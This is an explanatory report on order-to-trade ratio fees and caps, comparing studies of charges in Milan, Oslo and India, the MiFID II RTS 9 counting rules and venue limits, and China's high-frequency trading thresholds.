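Volatility in Italian stocks rose after the charge on all three of Capelle-Blancard's measures, then fell by about as much after the 2013 taxes. On one measure, a model of the daily variance of returns, the figure for large stocks rose by 1.26 from an average of about 6.4 and then fell by 1.33. "No net effect" is a fair summary of the whole period, but it leaves out the estimates for the charge alone, which indicate that the charge made prices more volatile.

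The debt crisis is a better explanation. Italian shares were more volatile than German ones for much of 2012 and calmed down in 2013, so in a comparison with Germany, that rise and fall would look like the effect of whichever Italian rules began at the time. Capelle-Blancard also suggests that the crisis explains why Italian stocks were more volatile than German ones overall. If the crisis could distort the volatility estimates this much, it could also distort the liquidity estimates, in either direction.

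For the first few months, Friederich and Payne's results deserve more weight because they measured depth directly, matched their stocks and studied a period close to the date of the charge. Neither study shows whether Milan's order books were still thinner a year later, because Friederich and Payne's data stop after four months and Capelle-Blancard's don't include order books.

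## Ratio charges that exempt some orders: Oslo and India

Milan's charge counted every new order alike, and it reduced market depth somewhat as well as cutting wasteful orders. Five months later the Oslo Stock Exchange, Oslo Børs, introduced a ratio charge meant to spare useful orders. India's largest exchange, the National Stock Exchange (NSE), had already tried a charge without exemptions in 2009, and in 2012 it introduced one with several. Economists have studied all three schemes and reached conflicting conclusions about exemptions.

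### Which half of a quote counts

From September 1, 2012, a trader in Oslo could send 70 free messages a month for each order that led to a trade. Every message above that cost NOK 0.05, a little under one US cent. In *Oslo Børs To Discourage Excessive Order Activity* (2012), an announcement carried by the industry news site Mondo Visione, the exchange complained about the cost of bandwidth and a loss of confidence in the market. But its chief executive, Bente Landsnes, said high order activity was "not in itself necessarily negative".

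According to *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018), Oslo Børs calculated its ratio without counting orders that stood unchanged for more than a second, changes that improved an order's price or volume, or orders that had to trade immediately or expire. It did count orders that a trader cancelled within a second, and changes that worsened the price or volume of an order less than a second old.

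Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at NOK 99.95 and to sell it at NOK 100.05. The share's value rises by 10 øre, so the firm raises its prices to 100.05 and 100.15. The higher buying price is better for sellers, so that message does not count. The higher selling price is worse for buyers, so that message counts unless the old offer had stood for more than a second. If the value falls, the message lowering the selling price does not count, and the one lowering the buying price does.

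At most half of the firm's updates therefore count. A market maker who reprices 50 times between trades sends 102 messages per trade, but only about 50 count toward Oslo's allowance of 70. If every message counted, 34 price moves per trade would use up the allowance. Under the Oslo rules it takes about 70 price moves, each within a second of the one before.

However, the half of the changes that protects the firm still counts toward the charge. When good news arrives, a market maker loses money on its old selling offer unless it withdraws the offer, and that withdrawal counts. The exemption also depends on how the firm writes its program. If the firm cancels its old buying offer within a second and enters a better one, instead of changing the price, the cancelled order counts because it was short-lived.

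Oslo Børs also stopped firms from lowering their ratios with tiny trades, which Italy had not done. An order that led to several trades counted as one executed order, and an order that traded less than NOK 500 in total didn't count as executed.

### Did the fee change anything in Oslo?

Jørgensen and colleagues had the exchange's records of orders and trades for 119 stocks, with an anonymous code for each member firm. They counted every message, including those exempt from the fee, so they could compare the periods before and after it was introduced.

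| Average across stocks | Autumn 2011 | Spring 2012 | Autumn 2012, with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per trade | 24.4 | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| Depth at the best prices (NOK thousand) | 200 | 267 | 291 |
| Spread | 3.43% | 2.84% | 2.82% |
| Volatility over ten minutes | 0.81% | 0.60% | 0.51% |

After the fee began, depth rose, volatility fell and spreads stayed where they were, but markets had been calming down since the previous autumn. The average order-to-trade ratio fell by 7.7 points, 7.1 of them before the fee. The remaining drop, from 17.3 to 16.7, is small enough to be chance. The ratio fell more in the most valuable quarter of companies, from 27.8 to 20.3, which was partly offset in the average by a rise among smaller companies. But the ratio for those large companies had already dropped from 48.6 before the fee.

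Two other changes around that time also complicate the comparison, because either could have improved liquidity and hidden some harm from the fee. Oslo Børs cut an hour from its trading day on August 6 to concentrate trading and improve the order book, according to Mondo Visione's *Oslo Børs To Reduce Opening Hours* (2012), though Jørgensen and colleagues date this change to September. On November 12, the exchange switched to a much faster trading system, as Mondo Visione reported in *New Oslo Børs Trading Platform For Equities And Fixed Income Instruments* (2012).

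To control for general trends, Jørgensen and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They compared stocks whose ratio had gone above 50 on at least one day between January and April with stocks whose ratio had not. They made the comparison in May, when Oslo Børs announced the fee, and in September, when it took effect. The new trading system came too late to affect this test. The shorter trading day applied to both groups, though it may have mattered more for heavily traded stocks.

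Jørgensen and colleagues found no statistically clear effect on any measure. Spreads and depth both got slightly worse in the high-ratio stocks, and they conclude that the fee did no significant damage. However, the test could easily have missed a substantial effect. With controls for company size, volatility and share price, the estimated loss of depth is about NOK 48,000, with a margin of error of about NOK 100,000 either way. High-ratio stocks had about NOK 290,000 of depth that spring, so the central estimate is a loss of roughly 17%, close to Friederich and Payne's comparable figure of 16% for Milan. The Oslo data are therefore consistent with anything from no harm to at least as much harm as in Italy.

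Two other tests are more reassuring. Spreads and volatility in Oslo fell slightly relative to those for the same shares on the largest rival exchange, though the evidence is weak and the shorter trading day could explain the drop. Oslo's contribution to finding new prices also held steady. On one standard measure, 76.3% of price discovery in the biggest stocks happened there in May and 75.6% in September. If market makers had left more outdated offers on display in Oslo, that share should have dropped.

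### The 64 heavy senders

Jørgensen and colleagues also calculated a ratio for each member firm in each stock, 2,375 in all. In May 2012 only 64 of these ratios were above 50, and the highest was 944. By September those 64 had fallen by 36% on average, while the others had risen by 54%.

Jørgensen and colleagues take this as evidence that the heavy senders reprogrammed their systems. Some of the change would have happened without the fee, because many firms selected for an unusually high ratio in May would have a more ordinary one by September, and those selected for low ratios would tend to rise. The same calculation for 2011 would show how much of the 36% came from this effect, but they don't report one. They also compare the two halves of September, reasoning that a firm with a high ratio would cut back before the monthly bill. In the 198 cases with high ratios in the first half, the average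 ratio fell by only 3% and the median didn't change.

Oslo Børs told Jørgensen and colleagues that no trader had ever paid the fee. This could mean that every firm near the limit adjusted, or that hardly any firm was near it. The 944 is a count of all messages in one stock, whereas the exchange calculated each trader's ratio with the exemptions applied, so a firm could look extreme in one stock and still owe nothing.

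### India in 2009: a charge on every order

The NSE introduced its first charge because some firms were slowing its trading system for everyone else by sending very large numbers of "unproductive orders", according to its circular to members, *Reduction in Transaction charges payable in respect of the Futures segment* (2009). From October 1, 2009, each member paid for orders above 100 per trade in equity derivatives, calculated daily. The lowest rate was 1 paisa (a hundredth of a rupee, or about $0.0002), rising to 2 paise above 250 orders per trade and 3 paise above 500.

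The NSE's charges were tiny. A firm that sent 200,000 orders and made 1,000 trades in a day would have owed about 1,000 rupees, or $20, if the first 100 orders per trade were free. In Milan it would have owed €1,000. Unlike Oslo's exchange, the NSE made no exceptions for particular traders or types of order.

In *When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?*, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas (2023) studied what happened to single-stock futures, which are contracts to buy or sell one company's shares later at a price fixed now. For comparison, they needed stocks that the charge was unlikely to affect. The NSE didn't charge for orders on its stock market, but traders who found futures more expensive could switch to the underlying shares, so the charge could affect those shares too.

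They found them among companies without futures. The Indian regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), allows futures only on companies that are large and heavily traded enough. Aggarwal and colleagues paired stocks that had futures with similar stocks that had just missed the criteria, matching them on market value, price, turnover, number of trades and the share of stock available to trade. Out of 156 stocks with futures, they could match 39. India's 100 most traded stocks had hardly any counterparts without futures, so the results describe the smaller end of the market. They compared the period from July 2009 to the announcement on September 7 with the last three months of the year:

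| Measure, futures on the 39 matched stocks | Before | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per trade | 25.8 | −4.2 |
| Half the spread (basis points) | 19 | −5.8 |
| Cost of trading 500,000 rupees at once (basis points) | 24 | −4.6 |
| Depth at the best prices | | about +14% |
| Price volatility within the day | 14.5% | −3.5 points |

All of these are statistically significant, and the improvement in liquidity is large. Prices followed a random walk slightly less closely over intervals of a few seconds, a sign that they took longer to absorb news, but this disappeared over longer intervals.

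Some of the traffic moved to the stock market, where messages per trade in the 39 companies' shares rose by 0.33, or about a quarter, from a low starting level of 1.3. Most of the increase came from firms trading with their own money. The shift seems to have done no harm, since depth in those shares rose by about 20% and spreads didn't change.

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that the charge discouraged orders that had made posting offers riskier. They find that after the charge, traders who post offers lost less to better-informed traders, and proprietary firms' offers stayed in the book longer. They report that these losses fell by 180 basis points, which can't be right because half the spread was only 19 basis points. Their regression estimate is 0.018, apparently in percentage points, or 1.8 basis points. That would explain about a third of the narrowing in the spread.

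The bigger problem is that the NSE made other changes on October 1. It cut its trading charges for futures and stocks (Business Standard, 2009), but by less than a tenth of a basis point, which can't explain much. A new type of order might explain more. *Do regulatory hurdles on algorithmic trading work?* (2016), an earlier summary by the same three economists, reports that the NSE introduced "spread orders" alongside the charge. Until then, traders who exploited price gaps had relied on "immediate or cancel" orders, which are cancelled if they can't trade at once. Most were cancelled, and they made up much of the load on the system. Spread orders let these traders do the same business more efficiently.

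In 2016, Aggarwal and colleagues thought the two measures had probably worked together, but the 2023 version of their paper attributes the effect to the fee. The method can't show which explanation is right, because only the stocks with futures were exposed to either the charge or the new orders. Any change in the futures market that October shows up as an effect of the charge.

### India in 2012: a charge with a free zone

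By 2012 computer programs were involved in about half of futures trading, and India's securities regulator, SEBI, was worried about firms flooding the market with orders. At SEBI's direction, the National Stock Exchange (NSE) introduced a charge on July 2, set out in its circular *Levy of charges for High Order to Trade Ratio* (2012). The charge applied only to orders from algorithms. Firms paid nothing up to 50 orders per trade, 1 paisa per order above that, and 5 paise per order from 250. A firm whose ratio reached 500 could place no new orders for the first 15 minutes of the next trading day, except to reduce its risk.

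The NSE did not count new orders and changes priced within 1% of the last trade, or orders under a scheme that rewarded firms for posting offers in certain contracts. SEBI wanted to protect the offers nearest the market price. In the futures that Aggarwal and colleagues studied, the best offers were typically 0.17% from the midpoint, so the 1% zone covered nearly all serious competition for trades. Cancellations counted at any price. A market maker could therefore change its offers within the zone without limit, but cancelling and re-entering an offer added one counted message each time.

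With 41 matched pairs, Aggarwal and colleagues found no clear change in the overall ratio. Traders did respond to the zone, as the share of futures orders priced more than 1% from the last trade fell by 13 percentage points relative to the comparison stocks. It also fell by 9 points in the underlying stocks, which carried no charge. Programs that trade the two markets together might explain this second drop, but so might something unrelated to the fee.

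They conclude that the second charge did little for liquidity, since depth and the cost of large trades showed no clear change. But two of their measures moved much as they had in 2009. The half-spread narrowed by 4.1 basis points from 17, and volatility fell by 2.8 points from 13.8. The evidence on the ratio is also too imprecise for a firm conclusion. The average had risen to 69 messages per trade, and the estimated effect of the charge was an increase of 7.7, with a margin of error of about 23. That margin includes a fall of 15, which would be a larger percentage drop than in 2009.

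In addition, 23 of the 41 companies in the sample were due to lose their futures at the end of September 2012, because SEBI had tightened its criteria for futures that July. Aggarwal and colleagues add a term to the regression to allow for this, but a futures contract in its last months may trade quite differently from one that will continue.

### SEBI widens the zone

The NSE doubled the rates in May 2013, according to its *Levy of charges for High Order to Trade Ratio* (2013). In 2020 it added higher bands, reaching 25 paise per order at 2,000 or more orders per trade, and limited the 15-minute ban to firms that had reached that ratio on three of the previous thirty trading days, according to a later NSE circular. SEBI also extended the framework to shares, so orders could no longer avoid it by moving there, as some had in 2009.

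The free zone later narrowed to 0.75%, which worked badly for options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, and the option's own price, called the premium, can be a small fraction of the share price. If a share rises 0.1%, from 1,000 rupees to 1,001, an option worth 10 rupees might gain half a rupee, or 5%. A market maker that adjusted its option prices to follow the share would have offers outside the zone almost immediately.

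SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026), which took effect on April 6, exempts option orders within 40% of the last premium or within 20 rupees of it, whichever is wider. For an option that last traded at 100 rupees, the exempt range was 99.25 to 100.75 and is now 60 to 140. For one that last traded at 10 rupees, every order up to 30 rupees is exempt. Very little ordinary quoting in options can now incur the charge. The Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India, a smaller exchange, told its members in an April 2026 circular that the rules for shares and futures, and the penalties, had not changed.

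SEBI also exempted all algorithmic orders that designated market makers send for market making, in any contract. It cited requests from exchanges and advice from its committee on secondary markets. It did not estimate how many orders the old zone had covered.

### Why the results differ

Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the lack of harm to Oslo's market to its exemptions, and contrast it with Italy, where every new order counted. In India, liquidity improved after the 2009 charge, which counted every order, and barely changed after the charge that exempted some. If exemptions protect liquidity, the 2009 charge should have reduced it.

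| Scheme | Messages that counted | Message traffic | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2012 | All | Messages per trade fell from 34 to 28 | Spreads widened by 9% |
| Italy, 2012 | All new orders | Heavy senders' ratios collapsed | Depth fell by 16 to 20% |
| Oslo, 2012 | Short-lived or worsened orders | Little change after the fee began | No clear change |
| India, 2009 | All | Ratio fell by 16% | Spreads narrowed by 31%, depth rose by 14% |
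| India, 2012 | Algorithms' orders outside 1%, and all cancellations | Orders moved inside 1% | Spreads narrowed, little else changed |

Oslo's result may need no special explanation, because a fee that changes little will do little harm, whatever its exemptions. Nobody paid the fee, few firms were near the limit, and the average ratio hardly moved after September. Jørgensen and colleagues answer that some firms had ratios far above 70 and brought them down, but an unknown part of that fall reflects the tendency of unusually high ratios to return toward normal. The contrast with Italy is also weaker than they suggest. They cite a 15% rise in Italian spreads, but Friederich and Payne's published study finds no clear change in spreads and a loss of depth about the size of the central estimate for Oslo.

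A second reply is that the charges may have removed different kinds of orders. In Milan, firms seem to have dropped offers that stood behind the best price, some of which investors had been trading against. In India in 2009, the problem orders were mostly "immediate or cancel", meaning they trade at once or disappear, so losing them doesn't reduce the depth of the book. Many were attempts to catch a price gap before someone else did. Fewer attempts would mean fewer losses for traders whose offers were out of date, which fits what Aggarwal and colleagues measured. It would also explain why a charge on every order could help in Mumbai and hurt in Milan. Oslo's rules would not have helped with India's problem, because Oslo Børs exempted immediate-or-cancel orders. The weakness of this explanation is that Aggarwal and colleagues don't report results by order type. They show that the clearest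 fall in messages per trade came from clients who were neither institutions nor proprietary firms, a group that includes informal fund managers as well as retail investors. The estimated fall for proprietary firms, the likeliest market makers, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Capacity may matter too. The NSE said its system was slowing down, and if it was, removing useless orders would have sped up the rest. The Canadian regulator was recovering the cost of surveillance, and the Oslo exchange complained about the expense of data but did not claim that orders were arriving late. But none of the studies measures delays before and after a charge. The NSE's circular is the only evidence that capacity was short, and nobody has shown that the improvement in 2009 came from a faster system.

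Traders' ability to leave explains less of the difference in liquidity effects, because they could leave in all three places. Traders in Oslo's larger stocks could go to Stockholm or the pan-European venues, and traders in Milan had similar choices, yet neither exchange lost much business. The NSE had 98% of Indian equity derivatives trading, so the practical alternative was its own stock market, and some orders did go there.

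Changes in trading software complicate the comparison between Italy and Norway in particular. Borsa Italiana switched software in the second quarter of 2012, as planned, according to *Nytt handelssystem og nye handelsregler* (Woxholt, 2012), a presentation on Oslo's move to the same system. Oslo's difference-in-differences test ended before its switch, but the Italian test may have included some days after Milan's.

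Comparing India's two charges doesn't isolate the effect of exemptions, even though both applied to the same exchange and the same kind of contract. Between 2009 and 2012 the allowance also halved, the rates changed, the charge narrowed to algorithms, and those algorithms went from a minority of futures trading to about half of it. Traders did respond to the definition of a counted order, since the share of orders outside the 1% zone fell sharply while the total ratio didn't. To find out whether exempting orders protects liquidity, an exchange would have to run the same charge with and without the exemption, on similar stocks at the same time, and none of the four countries did that.

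## How MiFID II counts orders and how venues set the maximum ratio

The charges in Italy, Norway and India mostly let a firm send as many orders as it would pay for, whereas the EU sets a cap. Since January 2018, Article 48 of MiFID II has required exchanges to have systems that limit each member's ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions. Exchanges must also be able to slow the flow of orders, measured in messages per second, when their computers near capacity. The cap also applies on other electronic trading venues, but not where brokers arrange trades by voice.

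EU law prescribes how venues calculate the ratio but does not set the maximum. In its *Draft regulatory technical standards on the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions* (2015), ESMA wrote that venues could set the maximum at whatever level they considered appropriate. The European Commission left that sentence out of the final regulation, but venues have chosen their own maximums since then, ranging from 50 to 5,000,000.

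### Germany's law of 2013

Germany had a similar rule four years earlier. The Bundestag's *Hochfrequenzhandelsgesetz* (2013), or High Frequency Trading Act, requires traders to keep an appropriate ratio of orders, changes and deletions to trades. It also requires exchanges to charge a fee for excessive use of their systems. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange and its electronic market Xetra, told members in *HFT Bill* (2013) that the exchanges would have to determine the appropriate ratio.

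In a later circular, Deutsche Börse (2013) planned to start applying the limits on December 1, after two months in which members could test their systems against them. According to *Regulating automated trading*, an article from the trade association FIA, its derivatives exchange, Eurex, also identified traders likely to exceed the ratio in certain products, met them to discuss changing their behavior, and began sending members their own ratios in October. Eurex contacted these traders openly, whereas Friederich and Payne could only guess that Borsa Italiana had contacted its heaviest senders.

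### What counts as an order

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), known as RTS 9, requires each venue to calculate ratios for every member in every security, at least once per trading session. A member that trades 300 different stocks therefore has 300 separate results a day, and a low ratio in one stock can't make up for a high ratio in another. The Milan exchange had pooled about 250 stocks into one ratio per firm. The Commission required separate ratios because heavy ordering might make the price of a particular security too volatile.

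The venue uses two formulas:

ratio by number = (total number of orders / total number of transactions) − 1

ratio by volume = (total volume of orders / total volume of transactions) − 1

A member is in breach if it exceeds the venue's maximum on either formula. The subtraction removes the orders that traded, so a member whose orders all trade in full has a ratio of zero.

Venues count every message a member sends about an order, including changes and cancellations, as an order. They leave out cancellations that follow an auction, a lost connection or the use of a kill switch, which withdraws a firm's orders in an emergency. Without the kill switch exception, a firm with a faulty program might hesitate to withdraw its orders because doing so would raise its ratio.

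An annex to RTS 9 gives the weight of each type of message:

| Message | Orders counted |
|---|---|
| New limit order | 1 |
| Deletion of a limit order | 1 |
| Change to a limit order | 2 |
| Immediate-or-cancel order that doesn't trade | 2 |
| New two-sided quote (an offer to buy and an offer to sell) | 2 |
| Change to a two-sided quote | 4 |
| Pegged order | 1 |

A change to an order counts twice because the Commission treats it as a cancellation and a new order. A pegged order, which the venue moves to follow the best price, counts once however often it moves. Two traders whose offers follow the best price equally closely can therefore have very different ratios if one uses a pegged order and the other has its own program send the changes.

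Suppose a member sends 500 new limit orders in one share, changes orders 400 times and deletes 90. Ten of its orders trade, and the other 400 expire at the close. The member has sent 990 messages, but the count is:

500 × 1 + 400 × 2 + 90 × 1 = 1,390

Dividing the order count by the ten trades gives 139, and subtracting 1 gives a ratio of 138. If each change counted once, the ratio would be 98.

The ratio by volume can be much higher. If every order in this example were for 300 shares and every trade for 100, the orders would add up to 417,000 shares and the trades to 1,000, a ratio of 416. (This assumes that the venue also counts the volume of a change twice, as Frankfurt does.) A firm that offers large quantities and trades in small pieces gets closer to the limit than one that offers only what it expects to trade. This incentive to offer less is odd, given that Italy's charge seems to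 have reduced the quantity on offer in Milan. But it matters little where the limits by volume are high.

### Members with no trades

A member may send orders in a security all day without trading. Neither formula works in that case, because the number of transactions is zero. The answer in ESMA's *Order to Trade Ratio (OTR)* (2017) is to treat such a member as in breach if it sends more orders than the venue allows for a single trade. If the maximum is 10, a member shouldn't send more than 10 orders without trading. (Strictly, the formula would allow 11 orders for one trade, since 11/1 − 1 is 10, but the difference hardly matters at real limits.)

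German exchanges had already dealt with this by adding a small number to the bottom of the fraction, which they call a floor. On Xetra the floor is one trade, so the formula becomes:

ratio by number = total number of orders / (total number of transactions + 1) − 1

In the worked example, this lowers the ratio from 138 to 125. The floor helps members who trade little but makes no difference to a member with thousands of trades. Under ESMA's approach, a member's first trade leaves its allowance practically unchanged, whereas with a floor of one, the first trade doubles it.

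### Published limits

The limits that venues publish differ widely. The limits below are for the ratio by number and come from Wiener Börse's *Order-to-trade ratio*, the Frankfurter Wertpapierbörse (2023), which is the legal body for the Frankfurt exchange and Xetra, and three smaller venues: Equiduct (2025), Aquis' *Order to Transaction Ratios Requirements and Rules* and UBS MTF.

| Venue | Securities | Ordinary members | Market makers |
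|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Austrian shares | 5,000 for clients' orders, 30,000 for the firm's own | 50,000 |
| Vienna | Global shares, exchange-traded funds | 10,000 for clients' orders, 50,000 for the firm's own | 250,000 |
| Vienna | Bonds | 50 | 100,000 |
| Vienna | Certificates and warrants | 50 | 500,000 |
| Xetra | German shares | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Xetra | Foreign shares, exchange-traded funds | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
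| Frankfurt, outside Xetra | Shares, bonds, structured products | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Equiduct | All | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Aquis Matching Pool | All | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| UBS MTF, initial limit | All | 499 | 499 |

The last two rows probably describe the same venue at different times, since the Aquis document still contains the name UBS MTF. If so, the venue tripled its limit in April 2019.

The member in the worked example, with its ratio of 138, would be within every limit except Vienna's for bonds, certificates and warrants. An ordinary member making the same ten trades in a German share would have to send more than 1.1 million counted orders in a day to break Xetra's limit. A market maker would have to send more than 11 million, or about 360 a second throughout the eight and a half hours of trading.

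ESMA (2021) collected maximum order-to-trade ratios from venues across the EU for a review of its rules on algorithmic trading. The limits ranged from 50 to 5,000 for ordinary members and from 10,000 to 5,000,000 for market makers. Xetra and Equiduct now allow ordinary members up to 500,000, a hundred times the highest limit for ordinary members in the survey. Either some venues have raised their limits since then, or the survey missed them or classified members differently.

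### How venues choose, and what happens after a breach

Venues told ESMA that they base their limits on past trading, and some also consider the capacity of their systems, according to ESMA's *MiFID II consultation paper on algorithmic trading*. Most had one limit for all types of security. Vienna reviews its limits every year with the Austrian regulator.

A limit based on past trading will usually be above what members already do. One venue raised its limit for market makers from 150,000 to 500,000 in an annual review, partly because breaches had become more common in securitised derivatives, such as warrants. The increase makes sense if the firms were quoting normally and the old limit was too low. But a venue that raises its cap whenever members hit it isn't restraining them much. Another venue told ESMA that it was lowering its limits, and most left theirs unchanged.

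Penalties also vary by venue. Most venues either reject the offending order automatically or contact the member to find a solution. A member that keeps exceeding the maximum ratio usually receives a written notice and may have to pay a fine. UBS MTF published only that it would contact the member. Aquis may limit the member's ratio.

Deutsche Börse's *Order-Transaction Ratio (OTR)* (2024) lists the heaviest published penalties, which apply in Frankfurt. A sanctions committee can issue a reprimand, impose a fine of up to €1,000,000 or exclude a trader for up to 30 trading days. The exchange's management can also suspend a firm's admission for up to six months, or revoke it after repeated breaches. Few firms should incur these penalties by accident, since members receive three reports on their ratios during each trading day and one after it.

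Many venues cap the ratio and also charge a fee above a certain daily ratio. In Vienna, for example, a member that exceeds the limit gets a violation report and may owe an "excessive usage fee".

### How often the limits bind

Most venues told ESMA that they had very few or no breaches of their maximum order-to-trade ratios in 2019. Some respondents to ESMA's consultation took this as a sign that firms test and monitor their algorithms properly.

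A simpler explanation is that the limits are high. Milan's heaviest sender in early 2012 averaged 1,947 new orders per trade. If it cancelled nearly all of them, its ratio under RTS 9 would have been about 3,900. That is below every limit for shares in Vienna and about a twenty-fifth of Xetra's lowest limit. The 1,947 figure is an average over many stocks, and the firm's ratio in a single quiet stock could have been far higher. Still, most caps on shares would have allowed the average behavior that CONSOB found excessive.

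In its consultation paper, ESMA doubted that venues' widely differing maximum ratios could give investors equal protection, and proposed that the EU let it set a maximum for each type of security. The vast majority of respondents welcomed the aim but opposed the proposal. They argued that no single number could suit venues with such different levels of trading, and that an artificial cap would make market makers compete less on price. Several added that nobody had shown that the lack of a common maximum put investors at risk. The few supporters wanted equal protection across the EU and thought that monitoring the ratio helps protect venues' systems.

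ESMA dropped the proposal in its 2021 report. It had found no significant shortcomings in the first years of MiFID II, and it accepted that venues were better placed to weigh liquidity, the mix of traders and system capacity. It warned venues not to let their freedom to set limits make the rule redundant, and said they should be able to show that their limits help reduce unexecuted orders. A low number of breaches can't show this, because traders would rarely breach a limit of five million even if it had no effect on their behaviour.

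### What a normal ratio depends on

ESMA's critics had a valid objection to the single number. Khomyn and Putniņš gave a formula for a market maker's ratio and also estimated how much each factor matters in US stocks. Their estimates are correlations that hold the other factors constant.

Trading volume has the largest effect of the three factors. A rise of one standard deviation, a typical difference between stocks or days, is associated with a ratio about a third lower (the reported figure is 42% on a logarithmic scale). Each additional exchange on which a stock trades is associated with a ratio about 8% higher. Volatility has a small effect, with the ratio about 3% higher on days when the whole market's range from low to high is one percentage point wider. The usual range is 1.35%, so a range of 6% would raise the ratio by about 15%, if the relationship holds that far.

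The number of messages per trade also varies with the time of day. US stocks averaged about 17 between 10 am and 3 pm, but 53 in the last hour. RTS 9 allows venues to calculate the order-to-trade ratio over periods shorter than a session, and a venue that did so would see higher ratios near the close from ordinary trading.

Khomyn and Putniņš conclude that limits and taxes on messages do the most damage where the order-to-trade ratio is naturally high, as in low-volume stocks, so they may reduce liquidity where it is already scarce. A limit set above the ratio that ordinary market making produces may do no harm and could curb excessive messaging.

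### Why a flat cap weighs most on quiet shares

Suppose one market maker is on the other side of every trade in three shares, and each share's price moves 2,000 times a day. The firm updates its bid and offer after each price move and each trade. RTS 9 counts a two-sided update as four orders, so under a flat limit of 499, UBS MTF's initial figure, the firm can make 125 updates per trade.

| Trades a day | Updates the firm wants to send | Updates the cap allows |
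|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7,000 | 625,000 |
| 200 | 2,200 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 2,005 | 625 |

The market maker in the busiest share could send about 90 times as many updates as it needs. In the quietest share, the firm can send about one update every 49 seconds, less than a third of what it wants. It will have to quote a wider spread, offer fewer shares, or stop quoting.

The example overstates the problem somewhat, because quiet shares tend to have wide spreads, and a wide spread gives the firm less reason to change its quotes after a small price move. But a flat cap would treat all shares equally only if the number of updates fell as fast as the number of trades, and the estimates above suggest that it doesn't.

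The same difficulty arises on a small venue. If the middle share's 200 trades were spread over several venues and one of them got only four, the cap would allow 500 updates there, but the market maker would still want to follow all 2,000 price moves.

A higher cap solves this but is useless for busy shares. Allowing the 2,005 updates in the quietest share would require a limit of about 1,600, which would let the market maker in the busiest share send two million updates a day. This may partly explain limits in the hundreds of thousands. A venue that uses one limit for many securities has to set it high enough for the quietest of them or penalize firms for quoting there.

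Some venues vary their limits in the direction that Khomyn and Putniņš's model predicts. Xetra's limit for exchange-traded funds and for foreign shares, which trade mostly on their home exchanges, is five times its limit for German shares. But it sets the same limit for all German shares, regardless of company size. Vienna is strictest in bonds, certificates and warrants, where it limits ordinary members to a ratio of 50 but allows market makers 100,000 or more, so in practice only market makers can update their offers often.

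### Where the rule stands in 2026

The cap remains in force in the EU, and exchanges still include it in their rulebooks. The *Exchange Rules* (2026) of gettex, a German exchange, have separate sections on the order-to-trade ratio and the excessive usage fee.

On December 4, 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the requirements for operating exchanges and other trading venues from MiFID II, which each country writes into its own law, to MiFIR, a regulation that applies directly across the EU. The duty to limit the ratio is one of those requirements, so it would presumably move too. ESMA would also take over supervision of the most significant venues, according to the law firm Arendt in *EU Commission proposes radical overhaul of trading and post trading infrastructures*. ESMA, which once wanted to harmonize the ratio limits, would then supervise them directly at those venues.

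The Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026), a discussion paper for a March 4 meeting of national officials, reports that some member states expect the plan to make rules more uniform, while others worry about legal uncertainty and the cost of the transition.

The UK kept RTS 9, a European Commission regulation, when it left the EU. The version in the government's legislation database still had the same definitions, formulas and annex in May 2026. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the authorities power to modify it. In *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK markets, consulted until October 16, 2026 on changes to share trading, mainly to trade reporting, the rules for firms that trade with clients outside exchanges, and how markets cope with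 outages.

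## Message counts that mark out high-frequency traders

European exchanges set their caps so high that members rarely reach them. China's stock exchanges set much lower thresholds. An account that sends 300 orders and cancellations in one second, or 20,000 in one day, can keep trading, but the exchange classes it as high-frequency and regulates it more closely. France and Italy use similar thresholds to decide who owes a tax, and India uses one to decide which small investors must register their programs.

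### China's two thresholds

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued general rules on trading by computer program in May 2024 and left the details to the exchanges. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's detailed rules took effect on July 7, 2025. The Shenzhen and Beijing exchanges adopted the same definition of high-frequency trading, according to Global Times' *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading*. The definition's two numerical thresholds had already appeared in notices that the exchanges issued in September 2023, according to the China Securities Journal (2023).

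An account can qualify through one busy second or through steady activity that professionals would not consider fast. At 300 messages a second, an account would reach 20,000 in just over a minute, but 20,000 messages spread evenly over China's four-hour trading day come to about 1.4 a second. The thresholds are inclusive, so exactly 300 is enough, although Global Times and some law firms describe the line as "over" or "more than" 300.

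Neither threshold considers whether orders trade, so an account that sends 20,000 orders would be classed as high-frequency even if all of them traded. This could easily happen to a fund that splits large purchases into thousands of small orders. The exchange excuses such investors from the extra reports if they split orders to reduce their effect on the price or to treat their portfolios fairly, but they stay in the class and could still owe any fees that come with it.

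A trader who cancels and replaces both a buy order and a sell order sends four messages each time the price moves. At that rate, 5,000 price moves a day across all the stocks in the account are enough to qualify the trader as high-frequency. Securities firms that make markets in stocks follow separate rules.

### What the label brings

All program traders in Shanghai must report their funds, borrowing, strategy and software, along with their highest message rate and daily message count. High-frequency traders must also report where their servers are, submit a test report on their system and explain what they would do if it failed. The exchange compares what traders report with how they trade, and can suspend an account if the two don't match. It can also punish high-frequency traders more severely for abnormal trading, such as repeatedly cancelling orders within a second.

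In July 2024 the CSRC said it would study extra charges for message traffic and cancellations, to slow trading by raising its cost, according to Xinhua's *China to draw "red line" on algorithmic trading*. The 2025 rules allow the Shanghai exchange to charge these fees, and to charge heavy message senders more for market data, but leave the rates to be set later.

The stock exchanges don't appear to have set any tiered fee rates by late 2026. Mondaq's *CSRC's New Regulations on Programme Trading* noted, after the 2025 rules came out, that the exchanges had not yet published tiered fees. On November 22, 2026, Shanghai and Shenzhen announced fee changes, but Li (2026), in *Good News! Shanghai and Shenzhen Exchanges and China Clearing Announce Fee Cuts*, describes only reductions, worth about 1.4 billion yuan (roughly $200 million) at each exchange. Li's article is weak evidence, since an article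 about fee cuts might not mention a surcharge.

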